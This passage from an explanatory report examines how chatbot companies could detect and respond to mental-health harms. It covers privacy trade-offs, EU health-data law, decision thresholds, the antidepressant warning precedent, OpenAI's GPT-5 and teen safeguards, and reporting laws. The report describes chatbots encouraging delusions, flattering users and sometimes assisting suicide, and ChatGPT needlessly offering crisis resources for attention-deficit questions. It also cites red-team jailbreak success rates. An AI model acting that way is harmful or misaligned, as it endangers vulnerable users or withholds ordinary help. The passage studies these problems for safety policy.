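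Frequent publication weakens privacy because each release reveals a little more about the people counted in it. A person in distress all year would appear in 52 weekly counts, whose ε values would add up to 52, which is hardly any protection. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would have to use an ε of 1/52 each week. The standard deviation of the noise would be about 74, more than twice the count itself. Publishing quarterly would reduce it to 5.7, but a warning could arrive three months late. More sophisticated methods lessen this problem but don't eliminate it.

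The noise protects users only from people who see the published figures. The company still holds the conversations, and its staff could look at them.

### Health data under European law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing information about a person's physical or mental health unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

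A "possible mania" flag on someone's account is very likely to be health data under EU law, even if the person is well and the company holds only chats and a computer's guesses, not medical records. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted sensitive data broadly. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing sensitive data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it extended the protection to online orders for non-prescription medicines sold only by pharmacies, even though the buyer might not be the patient.

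The clearest exception is explicit consent, which suits volunteer panels and donated transcripts but requires more than a line in the terms of service. Other exceptions cover public health and scientific research, but they depend on EU or national laws with safeguards, so a company can't rely on them just by declaring its monitoring to be in the public interest. The exception for saving someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it may not cover a user in crisis who is still typing.

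Truly anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR, but a company still needs a legal basis to process the personal conversations used to produce them. This applies to Clio-style summaries and noisy counts. The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, so national law governs access to their transcripts. In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly binds health-care providers and insurers, and usually doesn't cover ordinary chatbot conversations.

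### Where privacy delays a warning

Every design gives up some privacy or some ability to detect harm.

| Design | Cost to users' privacy | Cost to early detection |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read flagged conversations | Strangers read intimate messages, many of them flagged by mistake | Some users may stop confiding in the chatbot |
| Clio-style summaries | Software reads the conversations, and details occasionally leak | Misses rare harms and can't follow one person's decline |
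| Noisy counts | Very little from the published figures | Hides changes in small groups, and frequent updates need more noise |
| Volunteer panel | Members share a great deal, by choice | Misses people who would never volunteer |
| Donated transcripts | May expose friends and relatives | Usually arrive after the harm |
| Early deletion | Less data to leak | Investigators can't look back at a slow harm |

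Privacy and detection conflict most when a harm is rare, severe and new. Suppose 12 users develop the same strange delusion in one month. A noisy count would work quite well for 12 cases, but only if somebody had already thought to count that delusion. Clio could discover a delusion that nobody had thought of, but it would discard a cluster of 12. A company could make an exception and let two or three clinicians read such small clusters, without account names and with an outside auditor checking what they opened. The 12 users would lose some privacy, and the clinicians would have a duty to do more than report the cases, so the crisis team would need a way to reach those users.

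## Acting on a warning

A team that finds 12 users with the same new delusion has to decide what to do before anyone can prove the chatbot caused it. Waiting for proof can be dangerous, as it was with rofecoxib, which stayed on sale for four years after the VIGOR trial. But a hasty response can also hurt people, including some who were never at risk.

### Matching the step to the evidence

Investigating is the easiest response, and one well-documented case is enough to justify it. A clinician can read the 12 transcripts in a day or two while engineers check whether an older model gives the same replies.

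The company can also change the model's behaviour or withdraw the model. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A company that restores an old version over a false alarm can bring the new one back, so it doesn't need strong evidence to act. Several users with similar delusions, and transcripts showing that the model encouraged those delusions in similar ways, would be enough.

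Extra protections for some users, such as sending their conversations to a more cautious model, require some evidence about who is in danger. A public warning requires more evidence, because people may keep believing it after the evidence changes. Restricting access requires the most, because it takes the product away from many people who use it safely.

In all of these decisions, a team can decide to act if p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the harm is real, H is the amount of harm the step would prevent if it is, and C is the step's downsides, such as lost features and upset users. H and C need the same unit. For example, if an update may be causing 50 hospital admissions a month, the team could express C as the number of monthly admissions it considers equally bad.

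| Step | Admissions prevented a month if the harm is real (H) | Monthly cost in equivalent admissions (C) | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add protections in risky conversations | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Restore the previous version | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Warn the public | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Bar people with a psychiatric diagnosis | 20 | 18 | 90% |

If the team puts p at 20%, it should restore the previous version, which would prevent 8 admissions on average (0.2 × 40) and have downsides equivalent to 4. It should wait to issue a public warning, which would prevent 3 and have downsides equivalent to 6. Team members don't have to agree on p, since someone who puts it at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% should both vote to restore the previous version.

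The steps also affect each other. Restoring the old version leaves at most 10 admissions a month. Barring people with a diagnosis might then prevent 4 of those admissions but cause a loss equivalent to 18, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the harm were certain.

The rule doesn't require statistical significance, so a signal too weak to publish can still justify a cheap, reversible step. Its weakness is that p and C are judgements made by the company, which pays most of the cost of acting while users suffer most of the harm. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) describe the incentive in *Online Harms AI Audit*: a chatbot that refuses too much loses customers, but a user it harms rarely leaves, and often nobody else finds out. A company could limit this bias by agreeing its thresholds with outside clinicians before it releases a model.

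### The antidepressant warning

Regulators faced this kind of decision about antidepressants in 2003. That May, British regulators advised against giving the antidepressant paroxetine to anyone under 18. The FDA issued its own advisories, but the drug trials had recorded suicidal thoughts and behaviour inconsistently. The FDA therefore had suicide experts at Columbia University reclassify the reports without knowing who had taken the drug (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*).

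The FDA then pooled data from 24 trials covering about 4,600 young patients. About 4% of those on antidepressants developed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, according to Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents*. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. Spielmans and colleagues caution that this may not hold for ordinary patients, because the trials followed people closely and most excluded anyone actively suicidal.

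In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning about suicide risk, its strongest kind of warning, on antidepressants for children and adolescents, but it did not ban the drugs. MDedge's *Antidepressants raise suicide risk data show* reported that FDA researchers stressed that doctors should weigh the risk against the patient's need. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to people under 25. It also added a reminder that depression itself raises the risk of suicide, which Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* called an unusual move.

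The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely. *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) found only one sound study that had measured monitoring, which showed no increase. Across the studies reviewed, doctor visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist.

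Researchers still dispute whether the warnings about antidepressants led more young people to attempt suicide. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used American insurance records from 2000 to 2010, which covered about 1.1 million adolescents. Antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% after the warnings, and suicide attempts rose by almost 22%. Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

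However, the insurance records didn't count suicide attempts reliably, so Lu and colleagues counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs instead. Spielmans and colleagues point out that two researchers from an earlier study of this measure objected to Lu and colleagues' use of it. Many such poisonings result from accidents or drug misuse, and many suicide attempts don't involve these drugs.

Spielmans and colleagues also note that the share of people taking antidepressants changed by less than one percentage point. That is compatible with a 31% fall in use, because only a few adolescents in every hundred took the drugs before. But it makes the 22% rise in poisonings harder to explain. If fewer than 1% of adolescents went without the drugs and they alone caused the rise, they must have added poisonings at more than 22 times the average adolescent's rate. This isn't impossible, because depressed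 teenagers start from a much higher rate and the drop in doctors' visits may have affected others too.

Soumerai's review goes further than Lu's study and reports marked increases in suicide deaths as well as poisonings. Lu and Soumerai worked on both, so the review isn't an independent check. Spielmans and colleagues think the studies attributing harm to the warning are weak. One of the most cited attributed a rise in youth suicides during 2004 to the warning, which wasn't issued until October of that year.

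The evidence that antidepressants made some young people suicidal comes from randomized trials, so it is stronger than the evidence that the FDA's warning did the same. But even if the warning made no one suicidal, the FDA's critics can still point out that it apparently didn't increase monitoring, as it was meant to, and that fewer depressed teenagers got care.

Antidepressant use also fell among people the warning didn't cover. In Lu's data, it fell by 24% among young adults, before the FDA had extended the warning to them, and by 14.5% among older adults, to whom the warning never applied. A Japanese study, *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, cites similar effects elsewhere. Such effects can fade. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* reports that prescribing in Britain and the Netherlands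 changed when the media covered the warnings, but use of the main class of antidepressants still doubled over ten years.

FDA advisers later made a different choice about epilepsy drugs. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Extends Antidepressant “Black Box” Warning On Suicidality To Young Adults* notes that they accepted that the drugs carried a signal for suicidal thoughts and behaviour but opposed a boxed warning because they thought it might do more harm than good. Stopping treatment can be fatal for someone with epilepsy.

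A warning that chatbots can trigger psychosis in vulnerable people could also have unintended effects. A lonely man with no risk of psychosis might give up a chatbot that is his only source of conversation, and a patient might stop telling her psychiatrist that she uses one. Giving up a chatbot is usually less dangerous than giving up medicine, so C is probably smaller here. It isn't zero, though, because some of the Danish psychiatric patients seemed to benefit from chatbots.

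A better warning would describe a situation and tell people what to do, such as "If you have hardly slept and a chatbot is telling you that you've discovered something extraordinary, stop and show the conversation to someone you trust." Whoever issues the warning should also measure whether people follow the advice and whether they stop doing other things that were good for them.

### Repairing the product or restricting some users

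Withholding abacavir from vulnerable patients worked well because a blood test could identify them, but no such test exists for chatbot harm. Barring people with psychotic disorders from chatbots could have prevented at most 8 of the 95 cases that people reported about themselves to the Human Line Project. Barring everyone with any psychiatric diagnosis could have prevented at most 52, and it would have shut out a vast number of people who were in no danger.

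A repair that prevented 65% of the harm for everyone would have spared about 62 of the 95. It would also have protected people whose vulnerability nobody knew about, without requiring anyone to disclose a diagnosis.

Big improvements seem technically possible. Steel and colleagues tried to extract harmful material from four companies' chatbots in 420 multi-turn conversations. They succeeded in 2% of attempts with one of Anthropic's models and 67% with Google's Gemini app. The rate for Meta's app was only 5%, because a filter blocks dangerous requests before the model can answer. However, these were deliberate attacks, and a filter that catches a request for self-harm instructions may not stop a chatbot from flattering a user for three weeks.

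### How OpenAI measured its repair

OpenAI updated GPT-5 for all users on 3 October 2025. Later that month, it announced that undesired responses had fallen by 65% in conversations about psychosis or mania, 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated these reductions by comparing the new version with the August one in real conversations. It counted a response as undesired if it did not fully comply with guidelines that OpenAI had written and checked with outside experts.

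Clinicians also compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies about severe mental illness, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than the headline ones, but they aren't directly comparable because this comparison used a different older model and unusually hard conversations.

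The jump in OpenAI's automated mental health scores, from 27% to 92%, is weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low and almost any different model would have looked better. The estimate from real conversations avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check it. None of the measures shows whether fewer users came to harm.

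An outside test gave partial support a few weeks later. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews technology for families, found that ChatGPT and three rivals had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still often failed to recognize other mental health conditions in teenagers.

### Special protections for teenagers

OpenAI has also tried to protect one vulnerable group separately. In January 2026, it began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model uses the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT is supposed to apply the safer settings, and an adult wrongly classified as a minor can prove their age with a selfie.

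ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised break reminders, tighter limits on romantic language and emotional dependence, and homework help that doesn't simply give the answer. Parents who had linked their account to their child's already received alerts in some high-risk situations, and OpenAI said it would add alerts about eating disorders.

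Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts just before the launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards. Its October report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so the verdict is harder to dismiss as hostility.

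To test the alerts, the researchers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. They talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. No parent's account received an alert. Weeks of testing on older accounts produced four alerts, one of which arrived three days after the first crisis message. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a suicide plan without her parents being alerted.

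OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours, as Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids*. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified, but didn't say how many. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Even if OpenAI is right, a family can believe it has protection that hasn't started yet.

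More sensitive alerts to parents would not help every child, because a parent may be part of the danger. One of the four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and she told ChatGPT that he would kill her if he found out.

The institute also examined 201 prompts for which psychiatrists had decided in advance that a teenager needed a crisis resource.

| Share of replies that | Before the launch | After the launch |
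|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression, is harder to explain by chance. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause. OpenAI says its own, larger data show more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period. Both findings could be right, since more teenagers in distress would lead to more referrals even if ChatGPT offered them less reliably.

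Age prediction did no better. Researchers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age but never switched them to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that some extra protections apply in the meantime. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the system never works, but a crisis like Ms. A's can develop within days, which may be before the system predicts the user's age.

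ChatGPT also made a small mistake that matters for monitoring. It asked a supposed teenager, who hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices, which of two replies they preferred. If OpenAI trains on such answers, it is using the preferences of people in psychosis to teach the model how to respond to them.

### Who has to report or act

Several laws now apply to chatbot harm, but few would make a company look for it among susceptible users.

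| Rule | Timing | Would it require detection in susceptible groups? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Since February 2025 | No, it prohibits conduct |
| EU AI Act: incident duties for high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026 | Partly, but it leaves out most chatbots |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | It requires a search for serious incidents, but not group by group |
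| EU Digital Services Act | In force for the largest services since 2023 | Closest to yes, for services that the Commission designates |
| California's SB 243 | Since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | Only for suicidal thoughts, in users of any kind |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Filed in June and October 2026 | No, unless a court order or settlement adds it |

The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A serious mental illness could count as a disability, but grief or a week without sleep probably wouldn't. A company can break the ban without meaning to, because the effect is enough. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives companies a reason to look for such effects, but also a reason not to record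 them.

Companies that make high-risk systems must monitor them after release and consider their effects on children and other vulnerable groups. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay most of the high-risk rules until December 2027. The delay would make little difference for chatbots meant for general conversation, because they usually fall outside the high-risk list, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

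Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can show they meet by following the code of practice. They must track serious incidents, including serious harm to mental health, and report them to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, they should look beyond the complaints they receive, for instance at news reports and social media. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect these duties. But a company has to report an incident only if it has reason to think its model contributed, so a rise in psychosis that nobody connects with the chatbot will go unreported, as heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib did.

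The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their service could harm minors or people's mental well-being, reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. Of these rules, only this one both names a susceptible group and makes a company look for harm before anyone reports it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but the duties begin only after the Commission designates a service. It is also uncertain whether designating the search feature would cover a private conversation about someone's dead brother.

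California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because unnecessary referrals would raise it without helping anyone in danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which called for them.

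Canada may go further. According to Steel and colleagues, Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would set separate safety duties for consumer chatbots and create an independent commission to enforce them.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI says that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states. The suits concern past harm, but a settlement could also require OpenAI to publish, for every new model, how often it gives harmful replies to minors and to people in distress, alongside the rate for everyone else.
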